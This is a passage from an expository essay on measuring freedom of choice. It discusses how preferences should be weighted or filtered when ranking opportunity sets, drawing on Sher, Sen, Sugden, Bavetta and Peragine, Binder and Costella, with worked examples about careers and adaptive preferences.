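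Arrow's ranking and the effective freedom ranking are therefore at opposite ends of a range. In Arrow's, the theorist trusts a single list of weights and can rank every pair of sets. In the effective freedom ranking, she trusts no list more than any other, so she ranks two sets only when every list gives the same result. These comparisons depend only on the order of the options, so rescaling the utilities can't change them.

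Many positions lie between the two. Suppose she believes that the share of fight-lovers, *q*, is between 40% and 60%. Then she can't rank {*w*} against {*z*}, because *w* is better if *q* is below 50% and *z* is better if it is above. But she can rank {*w*, *y*} above {*y*, *z*}, because their values are 5 − 5*q* and 3*q*, and the first is larger whenever *q* is below 62.5%. The effective freedom ranking doesn't rank this pair, since dance-lovers do better with the first set and fight-lovers with the second.

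A range of weights can also allow for doubt about utility scales. Suppose exactly 10% of the town loves fights, but their utilities might be anything from half to twice as large as she thinks. This has the same effect on the ranking as keeping the original utilities and varying the fight-lovers' weight from about 5% to 18%. Throughout that range, {*w*} ranks above {*z*}.

For Jill's careers, a theorist could use every weighting between the actual shares (60%, 36% and 4%) and equal weights for the three orderings. Under every such weighting, closing the foundry is a loss, of between 0.04 and 0.33, and engineering alone ranks above bell-casting alone. Engineering scores 2.6 against 1.08 with the actual shares, and about 2.33 against 1.67 with equal weights. With a 4% cutoff, the theorist could not rank those two careers.

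Some pairs remain unranked. A choice between teaching and bell-casting is worth 2.4 with the actual shares, less than the 2.6 for engineering alone, but with equal weights it is worth more. The theorist also has to justify stopping the range at equal weights. Her survey supports the end set by the actual shares, but the other end comes from her view that a rare taste deserves more protection than its share would give it.

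Sher proposes another intermediate range, made up of neutral judges. He would rank one set of options above another only when every neutral judge agrees. Neutral judges can have very different patterns of utility, but none of them expects, before learning her preferences, to favour one option over another. When people are certain to get whatever they choose, every neutral judge ranks a larger set at least as high as a smaller one.

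Neutrality has the same drawback as Pattanaik and Xu's plain count, because a neutral judge must rank a person whose only option is bliss equally with a person whose only option is suffering. Sher acknowledges the objection that bliss is far more worth choosing. Someone who began weighting preferences because some options matter more than others will probably think that allowing only neutral judges excludes the ones she most wanted to include.

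Results by Kochov and Galaabaatar, which Sher uses in his proofs, show that a range of weightings can represent any incomplete ranking of sets of lotteries that satisfies continuity, monotonicity and independence. The range is a collection of probability distributions over utility functions, and one set ranks at least as high as another exactly when every distribution in the collection ranks it at least as high. The results show that such a collection exists, but a theorist still has to choose which weightings to include.

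### Weights as value judgements

That choice doesn't have to be based on a survey. In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher describes a measure that lists the attributes an option could have, such as supporting the government or opposing it. Each attribute has a value, and the value of a set of options is the sum of the values of the attributes that appear in at least one option.

Suppose being able to support the government is worth 4 and being able to oppose it is also worth 4. Someone who can attend either a rally for the government or a rally against it has a set of options worth 8. Someone who can attend the rally for it, write an editorial praising it or go for a walk has three options, but her set is worth only 4. These values don't depend on how many people would want to attend each rally.

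The sum nevertheless has the same form as Arrow's. An attribute works like a taste that gives every option with that attribute a utility of 1 and every other option 0, and the attribute's value replaces the probability. Sher stresses that the two measures require different information, though they are mathematically equivalent. A theorist can find the weights for flexibility from facts about what people want or will want, but to weight attributes she has to judge how much being able to bring about each one matters to a person's freedom.

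Sher's example of Ann shows why someone might want the second kind of weight. Ann believes in being loyal to the government whatever it does, so everyone knows she would never criticise it. The option of criticising it therefore gives her no useful flexibility. Many people would still object if the government took that option away from her, and the chance that she will use it can't explain their objection.

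He takes a weighted average of the two kinds of value. If the right to criticise the government is worth 0 to Ann as flexibility and 6 in itself, and both kinds of value have equal weight, then it is worth 3 to her overall. The resulting ranking matches that of an imaginary person who is unsure what she will want, and whose possible preferences include some that Ann will never have.

This lets a theorist give bell-casting a weight above 4% without pretending that more people want to do it. But she gives up the main advantage of frequency weighting, that people can check the weights. If two theorists weight P3 at 4% and 20% because they disagree about how much the craft matters, a survey can't settle their disagreement. Frequency weighting also involves value judgements, although they are less visible. Sher points out that even a utilitarian who could measure everybody's happiness on one scale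 would still have to judge that happiness is what matters.

His combined measure can also conflict with the Pareto criterion, under which a change that everyone prefers is an improvement. Suppose everyone in a country is like Ann, and the government offers them all a small tax cut if they give up the right to criticise it. They would all accept. If the right has enough value in itself, the measure ranks the exchange as a change for the worse.

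## Whether a filter on preferences is paternalistic

An official who followed Sher's combined measure would turn down the tax cut on behalf of people who all wanted it. That is paternalism, because she would be replacing their judgement of what is good for them with her own. Here the theorist added a preference that nobody in the country holds, but critics more often accuse theorists of paternalism for leaving out preferences that people do have.

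### What a filter permits

Excluding P3, the ordering that puts bell-casting first, doesn't ban anything. Jill can still want to cast bells, and the foundry stays open. The harm comes when officials use the measure to decide what to do. Suppose closing the foundry would save the town £1 a year. If P3 counts, the official has to weigh that saving against a loss of freedom, but without P3 she has nothing to weigh it against, so £1 is enough reason to close the foundry.

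A filter can also make a disputed exchange look like a plain improvement. Suppose the town closes the foundry and spends the savings on slightly better engineering jobs. Under P1, the best option improves, and under P2, teaching remains the best option. If only those two orderings count, residents have strictly more effective freedom than before. If P3 also counts, the old and new sets of options are not comparable, because anyone who holds P3 has lost her favourite career.

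A defender of the filter can reply that measuring people's options doesn't authorise anyone to close any of them. People may have rights against interference whatever their options are worth. The official could then treat a measured loss as a reason against a policy without treating a finding of no loss as permission. But she would still have to ask the bell-casters what they want, since the measure might show no loss only because the theorist left their preference out.

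The charge of paternalism is weak when a theorist excludes the wish to be shot by prison guards, because she overrides hardly anyone. It is also weak when she is assessing the value of the options open to an unknown newcomer who hasn't yet said what he wants. It is strongest when Jill says she wants to cast bells and the theorist still records no loss.

Counting an ordering that Bob has given up contradicts him too, since he says he lost nothing from the ban on medical education. The practical effect is different, though, because when a policy only removes options, an extra ordering can give officials a reason to keep them open but never a reason to close them. It threatens Bob's own choices when officials use it to block an exchange he wants or to make him pay for medical schools he doesn't want.

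### Sen and Mill on whose judgement counts

Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, traced the disagreement to a tension he found in both Amartya Sen and John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wrote *On Liberty*. Both believed that freedom is an important part of well-being, but also that desires can adapt to circumstances, so what someone wants is not always a good guide to what would make her life go well.

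Sen's capability approach judges how well placed a person is by what she is able to do and be. It doesn't count every ability equally, because what matters is her freedom to live in ways she has "reason to value", in Sen's usual phrase. As Sugden reads him, Sen wants the public to judge through democratic politics which desires are rational. If the public decided that people have reason to want to be doctors, the ban would still count as a loss to Bob, even though he no longer minds it.

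Sugden reads Mill as tying a person's well-being to her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are. On this view, which Sugden shares, the limits on that freedom come from a fair initial distribution of resources, and the public does not need to judge what is ultimately valuable in human life.

On Sen's view, somebody has to decide whether people have reason to want a bell-caster's life before anyone can say what Jill loses when the foundry closes, whereas on Mill's view, Jill should have her fair share of resources and can decide for herself whether to spend it on learning to cast bells.

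Mill's view still requires some collective judgement, because a society has to decide what a fair share is. Even if no law forbids a destitute woman to study medicine, she isn't well placed to become a doctor. But people can argue about how large her share should be without deciding whether medicine is worth studying.

Bob's case also shows why "whatever they may be" has to include desires that a person doesn't currently have. Bob wants to farm and owns a farm, so he can act on his present desire. On Mill's view, the ban makes him less free only if his freedom includes being able to act on other desires that he had or might have.

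### Sen's answer

Sen replied in the same volume of *Utilitas*, in *Reason, Freedom and Well-Being*. Qizilbash (2011) later assessed the exchange in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*. He takes Sugden's complaint to be that society or theorists applying the capability approach could judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty on that basis. He thinks the complaint succeeds on a narrow reading of Sen. But Sen himself criticises the approach on that reading, because it leaves too little room for liberty. Qizilbash thinks the complaint has less force on a broad reading.

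One way to make the broad reading more specific is to add a condition that Qizilbash quotes from Sen's earlier work on social choice. It requires at least two people each to be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives. If a person is decisive over a pair, society must prefer whichever alternative she prefers. Suppose Jill is decisive between a world in which she casts bells and an otherwise identical world in which she teaches. If she prefers casting bells, society must rank that world higher, even if the public has judged that nobody has reason to want such a life.

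This would block the step from "no good reason to want it" to "no harm in taking it away", but only for the pairs it covers. The condition requires two people to be decisive over one pair each but doesn't specify which pairs, so Jill might be decisive over the colour of her curtains but not over her career. It also protects only the preferences people actually have. If Bob is decisive between medicine and farming, he will choose farming, and the social ranking will also put farming above medicine. Sen therefore still needs a judgement about what Bob has reason to value, which is what worried Sugden.

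Other critics, including the economists Ken Binmore and Richard Layard, have called Sen's position paternalistic. Séverine Deneulin's version of this criticism, as Qizilbash reports it, is that people who put the approach into practice will in effect use a list of valuable capabilities, and will usually look at what people achieve rather than at what they could achieve. Both habits make interference more likely. Somebody has to write the list before asking Jill what she wants, and a study that records only achievements doesn't show whether a woman chose not to go to university or had no chance to go.

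Sugden's evidence against Sen included the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who does use a list. Qizilbash replies that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on any desire they have, as long as they don't harm others. He thinks this answers the central part of the charge against her to some degree. A list of things that a government must guarantee can leave out bell-casting without making it easier to ban, if a separate principle protects choices that are not on the list. The danger is greater when the list is the only measure, and Qizilbash says both Sen and Nussbaum recognise the risk of illiberal restrictions in practice.

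### The majority in the expert's place

A theorist who uses a prevalence cutoff can say that she hasn't judged anyone, because she only asked people what they wanted and counted their answers. The respondents haven't judged Jill either, since a woman who says she would rather be an engineer is talking about her own life. So strictly speaking, nobody has replaced Jill's judgement of her own good with theirs.

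But Jill's preference still doesn't count if too few people share it. She might persuade an expert who thought bell-casting was pointless, but when the test is how many people share a preference, there is no judge for her to persuade.

In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill defends individuality against blind submission to the traditions of one's society, and his argument applies here. The Victorian Web sets out several of his reasons. Customs may come from too narrow a range of experience, and people may have misread that experience. Customs that suit ordinary people in ordinary situations may also fail someone who is very different from others or in unusual circumstances.

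A survey of preferences has these weaknesses too. In the country that barred women from medicine, it would reflect people's narrow experience. In Ravi's case, it would record his neighbours' tastes, which may be sound for them without showing which cinema suits him.

Custom constrains people more than a survey does, because people pressure those who depart from custom, while a survey only leaves them out of a calculation. But over time the results could be similar. If officials use the calculation to decide which trades and places to keep open, the uncommon ones will close first, and fewer people will find out whether they would have liked them.

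Weighting preferences by how common they are weakens the charge of paternalism. Jill's taste for bell-casting then gets a weight of 4% instead of being ignored. But if Jill is one of the 40 people who have this taste, the theorist still counts only 4% of Jill's loss.

Sen's democratic process involves public debate, so its results can differ from a survey's. The 40 bell-casters could persuade the other 960 people that the craft is worth having, even if none of them wanted to practise it. A vote might then protect the craft, although a survey would still find the preference in only 4% of the town. Conversely, if 30% of people like to gamble, gambling easily passes a 4% cutoff, but the other 70% could vote that nobody has reason to want it. Neither a vote nor a survey gives much protection to a taste that is both rare and disliked.

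### Counting only stable preferences

A theorist could try to filter preferences without consulting an expert or a majority. The philosopher David Gauthier required only that a preference be stable under experience and reflection. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, adds the usual demands of coherence, such as transitivity, and calls the preferences that pass "considered". This filter appeals only to the person's own values. Someone may want a thing that everyone else thinks worthless, and the preference still counts if it survives their own reflection.

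Whether people have many considered preferences is an empirical question, and the evidence Sugden cites suggests they may not. He says that a person who faces the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes has about a 25% chance of choosing differently the second time. His sources for this figure are Starmer and Sugden (1989) and Hey and Orme (1994), two experimental studies of how people choose between gambles.

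Such noise would make a prevalence cutoff unreliable for rare preferences, because they would look more common than they are. Suppose everyone has a true preference and mistakenly reports the opposite with the same probability, *e*, each time they answer. A person's two answers differ if she makes a mistake in exactly one of them, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This equals 25% when *e* is about 15%. If we ask Jill's 1,000 neighbours to choose between engineering and bell-casting, about 34 of the 40 who prefer bell-casting will say so, and about 141 of the other 960 will choose it by mistake. The survey would find the preference in more than 17% of the town, when the true figure is 4%. People probably make fewer mistakes about careers than about gambles, but even a small error rate can produce more false reports of a rare preference than true ones.

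A second result comes from an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), which Sugden describes. Participants first heard an annoying sound. The experimenters then asked each of them whether they would, hypothetically, listen to it again for a payment that they knew came from the first three digits of their social security number. Someone whose number began with 356 was asked about $3.56.

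Participants then stated the smallest payments they would accept for listening to the sound for various lengths of time. The experimenters drew prices at random, and anyone who had agreed to listen at the price drawn had to listen and was paid that price. This gave participants a reason to be honest, because asking for too much could lose them a payment they would have been glad to take. Participants with social security numbers above the median asked for 60% more than those with numbers below it.

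Sugden illustrates the result with two imaginary participants. Alan, whose number begins with 204, asks for $3.55, and Betty, whose number begins with 835, asks for $5.76. Neither figure is unreasonable by itself, so a theorist who looked only at Betty would find nothing to filter out. The theorist could discover the problem only by comparing Betty with other people, or by showing her a different number and asking her again.

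Few people have had to put a price on an unpleasant noise, so this experiment doesn't show that Jill would choose a different career if someone showed her a different number. Sugden also reports that economists disagree about how serious these findings are. Some argue that people make errors at first and discover their underlying preferences with experience. He calls the evidence mixed, because some of the anomalies become rarer with practice and others don't. Still, the findings mean that a theorist can't assume people have considered preferences about every choice. If she counts only considered preferences, she may have to say that a shopper loses nothing when half the shelves are empty, since the shopper might have wanted something different ten minutes later.

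Sugden resists that conclusion with an example. On a hot day, he goes into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He usually dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty, and after some hesitation he buys one. He wouldn't have bought it if the drinks had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is therefore unstable, but he values being able to act on it, and he still values this after thinking it over.

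### Opportunity to satisfy whatever one might want

Sugden therefore proposes to drop the filter and value the opportunity itself. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes his criterion as each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on each time they face a choice. He first proposed it in a 2004 article, *The Opportunity Criterion*, and developed it in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*.

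A contractarian theory has to be one that everyone can accept. If bell-casting is the only career a woman wants, she has little reason to accept a measure that leaves it out. Both she and an engineer could accept a rule that gives them more options, whether or not they ought to want them, so such a rule suits a contractarian theory.

Sugden tests the idea with the example of Joe, whose attitude to risk changes with his mood. In the first period, Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000. In the second, he can sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy, he prefers the ticket to £11, and when he is happy, he prefers £9 to the ticket. Each mood is equally likely in each period. If Joe is unhappy first and happy second, he buys the ticket, sells it back and loses £2.

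We can ask whether Joe would be better off with fewer options. Sugden supposes that Joe starts out unhappy and that, in either mood, he values not buying the ticket at 0 and buying and then selling it at −1. He values keeping the ticket at 2 when unhappy and at −2 when happy. The table gives the expected results.

| What Joe may do | By unhappy Joe's standards | By happy Joe's standards | Average of the two |
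|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell back later | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Buy, but not sell back | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unhappy Joe wants to stop the happy Joe from selling, and the happy Joe wants to stop the unhappy Joe from buying. If the two moods are weighted equally, full freedom ranks last, and no other weighting ranks it first. A theorist who tries to satisfy Joe's preferences will therefore have a reason to take away some of his options.

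Sugden answers that the person who lasts through both periods is simply whoever Joe is at each moment. That person wanted to buy the ticket and bought it, then wanted to sell it and sold it. He can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both actions as his own. Removing either option prevents him from doing something he may want to do when the time comes.

Sugden uses potential preferences to turn this into a ranking. One outcome dominates another if every potential preference ranks it at least as high, and one set dominates another if, for every outcome in the second, some outcome in the first dominates it. Every potential preference ranks keeping one's money above losing £2 for nothing. But potential preferences differ on whether the ticket is worth having, so once Joe has bought it, neither selling nor keeping it dominates the other. Having both options is then better than having only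 one. Sugden applies the same rule to the choice in the first period, and the arrangement with full freedom ranks highest.

Sugden's rule is stricter than Foster's. Whichever of her two moods she is in, Kamala prefers one of the extreme films to the middle one, so Foster's rule ranks the pair of extreme films above the middle film. Sugden's rule leaves the two sets unranked because there is no extreme film that she prefers to the middle one in both moods.

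The rule also depends on which preferences are admissible. If Joe could prefer to lose £2 for nothing, that outcome would no longer be worse than keeping his money. Sugden says in his 2018 book, as quoted in *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022), that one arrangement offers more opportunity than another if it contains the same options and something else that the person "might conceivably want to choose". Somebody has to decide what is conceivable. If anything is, opening the prison door onto armed guards gives the prisoner more opportunity, and if Sugden avoids this result by excluding being shot, he is also filtering preferences.

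His filter is very generous, which matters for the charge of paternalism. A theorist who asks whether anybody could conceivably want to cast bells will say yes, so Jill's loss will count. The theorist would overlook it only if she were wrong about what people can want, rather than about what is worth wanting.

### When neither set contains the other

The more preferences a theorist admits, the fewer opportunity sets she can rank. Fumagalli quotes Sugden as making "no attempt" to compare two sets unless one contains the other. But few policies only add or only remove options. If a town closes its foundry and opens a teaching college, a theorist who admits every conceivable preference can say only that residents have gained one option and lost another.

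A new college adds little if there is already one across the road, so a measure of opportunity might need to account for how different the options are. Fumagalli argues that this is hard to measure without using information about people's preferences. He concludes that opportunity is no more reliable a foundation for welfare economics than preference is.

Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes a way to judge some of these reforms. He allows a reform if people can keep the choices they made before it and it also gives them a rich set of opportunities to trade with one another. People take responsibility for the options they could have chosen before the reform but didn't.

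Crettez illustrates the proposal with a country that opens its borders to trade. He sets each person's transfer at the change in price multiplied by the amount the person used to buy, counting sales as negative purchases. To put numbers on this, suppose a farmer sells ten bushels of wheat to a weaver at £5 each, and free trade lowers the price to £4. The farmer would lose £10 and the weaver would save £10. Under the rule, the weaver pays £10 and the farmer receives £10. The payments cancel out because every bushel sold had a buyer.

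The farmer can now sell ten bushels for £40 and receive the £10 transfer, so he still gets £50. The weaver can buy ten bushels for £40 and pay the £10, so she still spends £50. Both can also make new trades at the new price. But the farmer could have sold twelve bushels for £60 before the reform, and now he would get only £58, including the transfer. His new set of options doesn't contain his old one, so Sugden's comparison doesn't rank the two. Crettez allows the reform because the farmer never chose to sell twelve.

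The proposal avoids ranking anyone's desires, but it gives up some protection for desires that people have not yet acted on. Suppose a town stops subsidising its foundry before Jill has started an apprenticeship there. She can carry on as before, so she has no complaint under Crettez's first condition. Bob fares better, even if he was already farming when the government banned medical education and can also carry on as before. The ban stops teachers and students from making a trade they both want, which counts against the ban under the second condition.

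Crettez also notes that Sugden later distinguished two versions of his principle. For an individual, more opportunity is always welcome. Sugden doesn't claim this for a whole society, where what matters is whether people can make mutually beneficial trades.

### People who want fewer options later

Sugden's criterion also doesn't easily account for people who want to restrict themselves. He treats every future preference as the person's own, so on his view a person can't gain anything of value by constraining one. Letting Joe choose among the three arrangements in the table would be no more valuable than giving him full freedom. But a gambler who asks a casino to turn her away next month seems to want such a constraint.

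The economist Christian Schubert pressed this objection. According to Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Schubert argues that people commonly want constraints, because constraints protect them from passing emotions, spare them from having too many options and help them see their lives as coherent. He concludes that most people would not accept Sugden's criterion as an account of their interests, and proposes to ask instead whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences.

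Sugden disputes some of the evidence. In one well-known experiment, shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could taste six. Sugden says later research has not replicated the result, and asks how it could fit with the success of Walmart and Amazon, which offer enormous ranges of goods. He also doubts that learning new preferences matters most to people. Someone doing her weekly shopping would probably prefer a well-stocked supermarket to a small shop selling only exotic things she has never tried.

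He adds that respecting future preferences doesn't mean obeying every impulse. A person can decide later to think carefully, or can cultivate the tastes she would like to have, and she will then act on the result. If the choice is left open, she delegates it to her later self.

Sugden partly concedes the case of the gambler. He accepts that some people would choose to have others restrain them, for example against an addiction, and that a contractarian theory has to take account of this. But he considers such cases exceptional and thinks his critics neglect the far more common ones, in which people have inconsistent preferences and no wish to be constrained. He gives no figures for how common either kind is, and even if the exceptions are rare, they may include some of the most important choices in a person's life.

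Self-constraint poses a problem for the free market that Sugden defends. In a market, a gambler can buy a way to lock herself out of one casino, but the casino next door can still offer her a seat. Sugden acknowledges in reply that some constraints work only if the law prohibits transactions that both sides want at the time. By his criterion, a law that made every casino turn her away would reduce her opportunities, even if she had asked for it.

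In a note to his earlier article, Sugden suggests treating a preference that a person disavows as if it belonged to somebody else, so that her problem becomes a game between two players. The gambler would then be filtering her own preferences, and a law that enforced her choice would not replace her judgement of her own good with an official's. The official would still have to decide whether to believe the statement she signed last month or the one she is making now at the casino door.

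## Using the person's own values, or no preferences at all

If everyone could filter their own preferences, as the gambler does, a theorist could choose the admissible preferences without an expert or a survey. Some writers have looked for each person's standard in what she knows about her options, the values behind her preferences, or the preferences she already holds. Others define freedom without preferences.

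### What the person is aware of

In *Measuring autonomy freedom*, Bavetta and Peragine list the potential preferences that fit what a person is aware of. On the usual reading of their notation, an option is relevant if at least one of these preferences ranks it best in her opportunity set. Her score is the number of relevant options.

Suppose Jill knows about engineering, teaching and bell-casting, and for each career, her list has one ordering that puts it first. Her score is 3. Nora can have the same three careers but has never heard of bell-casting, so no ordering on her list puts it first and her score is 2. If the foundry closes, Jill's score falls to 2 and Nora's stays at 2.

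Bavetta and Peragine derive this count from three axioms, which their proof uses as follows:

- Two people who each have exactly one relevant option have the same autonomy freedom, whatever the options are.
- If every option in a person's set is relevant and she gains another, her autonomy freedom increases, as long as all of them are relevant in the larger set.
- If one of Jill's sets offers as much as one of Nora's, and another of Jill's offers as much as another of Nora's, then Jill's two sets combined offer as much as Nora's two combined. This holds only when the sets being combined have no relevant options in common.

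The first axiom makes any single relevant option equal to any other. The third axiom lets us combine single options into pairs, and pairs into larger sets, so people with the same number of relevant options always tie. The second axiom ranks a person with more relevant options above a person with fewer. The result resembles Pattanaik and Xu's plain count, except that it leaves out irrelevant options.

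On this reading, the proof that irrelevant options make no difference has a gap. Bavetta and Peragine combine one relevant option with all the irrelevant ones and assume that it is the only relevant option in the new set. But suppose Jill's list contains only two orderings, one that ranks engineering first, teaching second and bell-casting third, and its reverse. When all three careers are open, teaching is never best and so is irrelevant. When only engineering and teaching are open, the reverse ordering ranks teaching first, so teaching becomes relevant. The proof therefore works only for lists where this never happens, or with a fixed test of relevance such as Romero-Medina's, under which an option is relevant if someone could choose it from all possible alternatives.

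A person can remain aware of what an option is like after they stop preferring it. If Bob knows what a doctor's life is like, the ordering that ranks medicine first can stay on his list even after he comes to prefer farming. In that case, the ban lowers his score from 2 to 1.

This measure misses the loss of options that people don't know about. A later chapter, also called *Measuring autonomy freedom*, in *The Economics of Freedom* (2012), describes the aim as assessing how rich a person's deliberation is. Nora deliberates about fewer careers than Jill, so her lower score makes sense for this purpose. But a town could exploit the same feature by removing bell-casting from its careers leaflets and closing the foundry a few years later, when the measure would show no loss for any school-leaver. We could object that changing the leaflets did the damage and that the measure would show a fall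 at that point, but it would do so only if someone had measured residents' awareness beforehand.

The first axiom also shares a weakness with the plain count, since a job that someone loves counts for no more than the least bad of several dreadful ones.

### The values behind a preference

Binder, in *Agency, Freedom and Choice* (2019), argues that a theorist has to look beyond a person's all-things-considered preferences to the values from which she forms them. Each person has several identities or deeper values, such as being a parent, a Catholic or a musician, and each of these may rank her options differently. Costella describes Binder's procedure for finding a person's reasonable preferences in two steps:

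1. Rank one option at least as high as another only if none of the person's identities ranks it lower.
2. Admit every complete and transitive ordering that is consistent with that ranking.

Suppose Jill has two identities. As the daughter of two engineers, she ranks engineering (*a*) above teaching (*b*) and teaching above bell-casting (*c*). As someone who loves working with children, she ranks *b* above *a* and *a* above *c*. Both identities rank *a* and *b* above *c*, so the first step does too. They disagree about *a* and *b*, so the first step leaves that pair unranked. The second step can rank the pair in three ways: *a* above *b*, *b* above *a*, or a tie.

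Bell-casting comes last in all three orderings, so it is never the best option when either of the other careers is open. Jill therefore loses nothing if the foundry closes.

Six years later, she joins a religious community whose members regard casting church bells as a vocation. This gives her a third identity, which ranks *c* above *a* and *a* above *b*. For every pair of careers, her identities now conflict over which ranks higher, so the first step ranks none of the careers and the second allows all 13 possible orderings. The procedure now counts the foundry's closure as a loss, but the foundry closed six years ago, when the procedure gave officials no reason to keep it open.

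A defender could include identities that Jill might acquire later, but would then have to decide which changes of identity are possible or likely enough to count. This is the original problem, applied to identities instead of preferences.

If none of a person's identities contains ties, adding another identity can add orderings but never remove any, so the theorist can rank fewer sets for a person with conflicting values than for someone single-minded. A person with only one identity has only one ordering, so the sets are again ranked by indirect utility.

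Because each identity has a veto, it matters what counts as one. If Jill treats her enthusiasm for a television series about bell-founders as an identity, bell-casting becomes admissible. Letting her decide respects her judgement, but an official paying for the foundry might want some evidence that her enthusiasm is deep.

The procedure does have an advantage over simply admitting each identity's ranking, because it allows for compromises. Consider a musician with young children. As a musician, he ranks touring above teaching music, and teaching music above staying at home. As a father, he ranks them the other way round. Neither ranking puts teaching music first, but it may be the best compromise, and Binder's second step admits orderings that put it first. It would do the same for a dismal job in a music shop that left him little time to play or be with his children if, both as a musician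 and as a father, he ranked it just above his least favourite option. The procedure uses only the order of the options in each ranking, so it can't distinguish a good compromise from a bad one.

Costella raises two practical difficulties. A person may not know what her deeper values are or how each of them ranks her options. Even if she does, other people would have difficulty finding out. Jill could say on a questionnaire whether she prefers engineering to teaching, but to rank them first as a daughter and then as someone who loves children, she would need more self-knowledge than many people have.

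Whether the procedure handles Bob's adaptation depends on how far it went. If he still sees himself partly as a healer, and as a healer ranks medicine above farming, the ban remains a loss. If he no longer sees himself that way after twenty years on the farm, the only orderings left may be ones that put farming first.

### Costella's return to ordinary preferences

Costella thinks a theorist needs much less information. She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people express themselves through what they choose. Giving a partner a particular present expresses something about the giver only if she could have picked another. An option a person turns down can therefore be valuable to her, because it lets her reject a different way of weighing what she cares about. Costella calls this self-expressive value.

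Some rejected options don't add any. To decide which do, she compares an option with the one that the person ranks best in the set. It adds self-expressive value if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The person can compare the two options all things considered. Costella borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone compares being a farmer with being the number nine. The number may win on mathematical beauty and the farmer on career appeal, but there is no overall comparison to make.
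- The person is not indifferent between them. Someone who would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an americano expresses nothing by picking one.
- The option is not worse than the best one according to everything she cares about. Bob would not choose to be beaten to death over living a fulfilling life however he weighed his concerns, so turning down the beating expresses nothing that embracing the good life doesn't already express.

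We can check the first two conditions from all-things-considered preferences alone. For the third, we also need to know whether the option loses on every one of her concerns, but not how all the options rank on each concern.

Costella then keeps Puppe and Xu's rule of pooling two sets and counting the essential options in each, but changes what makes an option essential. An essential option must now contribute to the person's self-expression, either as her best option or by meeting the three conditions. Suppose Bob cares about helping people and working outdoors. Medicine scores 3 for helping people and 0 for working outdoors, while farming scores 1 and 2. Before the ban, he gives helping people a weight of 0.7, and that weight drops as he adapts.

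| Weight on helping people | Medicine | Farming | Does having medicine as well as farming add self-expressive value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | Yes |

In the last row, Bob has fully adapted and ranks farming first. Medicine is still better for helping people, so it meets the third condition and remains essential. The old set of careers has two essential options and the set with only farming has one, as before he adapted. The theorist can use Bob's present preference and still conclude that the ban made him less free.

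The middle row is a problem for this solution. Partway through his adaptation, Bob is indifferent between the two careers, so medicine fails the second condition and he loses no self-expressive value from the ban. The loss disappears when the scores are equal and returns when he comes to prefer farming. Costella could answer that she is describing only one kind of value, and she does say that an option may increase a person's freedom without increasing self-expression. But a theorist would then need another way to account for Bob's loss when he has adapted only halfway.

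Her solution also assumes that adaptation changes how much weight Bob gives to each of his concerns, but not how the careers rank on each one. To support this, she surveys five accounts of adaptive preferences. Colburn and Welsch describe people who come to emphasise different aspects of their options or different goals. Bovens describes people who improperly settle conflicts between their criteria. As she reads Elster and Taylor, the person would still choose the lost option if it returned. She infers that on every account some of Bob's concerns would still favour medicine.

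That is persuasive if Bob's priorities have shifted, but people can also adapt by changing their minds about the options themselves. Suppose that after the ban Bob comes to believe that doctors do more harm than good. He now thinks farming is better than medicine both for helping people and for working outdoors. Medicine therefore fails the third condition, so each set has one essential option, and the ban again counts as taking nothing from him.

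This Bob still has an adaptive preference by Costella's definition, because losing medicine caused him to rank farming above it. The fable of the fox has the same structure. The fox decides that the grapes are sour, so he ranks them lower on taste, but he still thinks sweetness matters as much as before. Elster's and Taylor's accounts don't help either, because they describe people whose disposition to choose hasn't changed.

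She accepts that her approach fails in cases of higher-order adaptation, such as the woman who finds a mini-skirt worse in every respect, but she treats these as a separate phenomenon with its own literature. The case of Bob after he has turned against doctors suggests that they are hard to separate from other cases of adaptation, since losing one career was enough to change his view of it in every respect.

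Comparing each option only with the best one has another odd result. Suppose Bob prefers farming and is offered a post in a well-run hospital, then a second post in a badly run hospital, which is worse in every respect he cares about. The second post is still better than farming for helping people, so it meets all three conditions and adds as much to the count as the first. A government could raise his score by offering him poor copies of a career he doesn't want. Binder's procedure avoids this because all of Bob's identities would rank the well-run hospital higher, so the badly run one could never come first.

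Costella also considers an objection to her third condition. Chris cares about sustainability, animals and good food, and on all three he prefers noodles with tofu to steak. Yet ordering the noodles when steak is on the menu seems to make a statement. She replies that the steak adds to his self-expression only because people around him like steak, and she doubts it would add anything in a society without meat lovers. This is a sensible account of Chris, but in giving it she concedes that an option can sometimes add self-expressive value even when it is worse on everything a person cares about. It also makes the value of his menu depend on his neighbours' tastes, which was an objection to counting preferences by how common they are.

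### Leaving preferences out

If Bob's freedom doesn't depend on what he wants, adapting his preferences can't change how free he is. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, set out the starkest form of this view, the "pure negative" conception of freedom. It holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's conduct or dispositions prevent her from doing it. This applies to any action and any prevention by another person.

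The government prevents Bob from becoming a doctor, so he is unfree to become one both before and after he loses interest. Likewise, if someone closes the foundry and this prevents Jill from casting bells, she is unfree to cast them, whether or not bell-casting is reasonable or popular. Even the prisoner's case looks less strange. When the guards unlock his cell, he becomes free to step outside and be shot, but he is still unfree to walk away alive, because they would prevent it.

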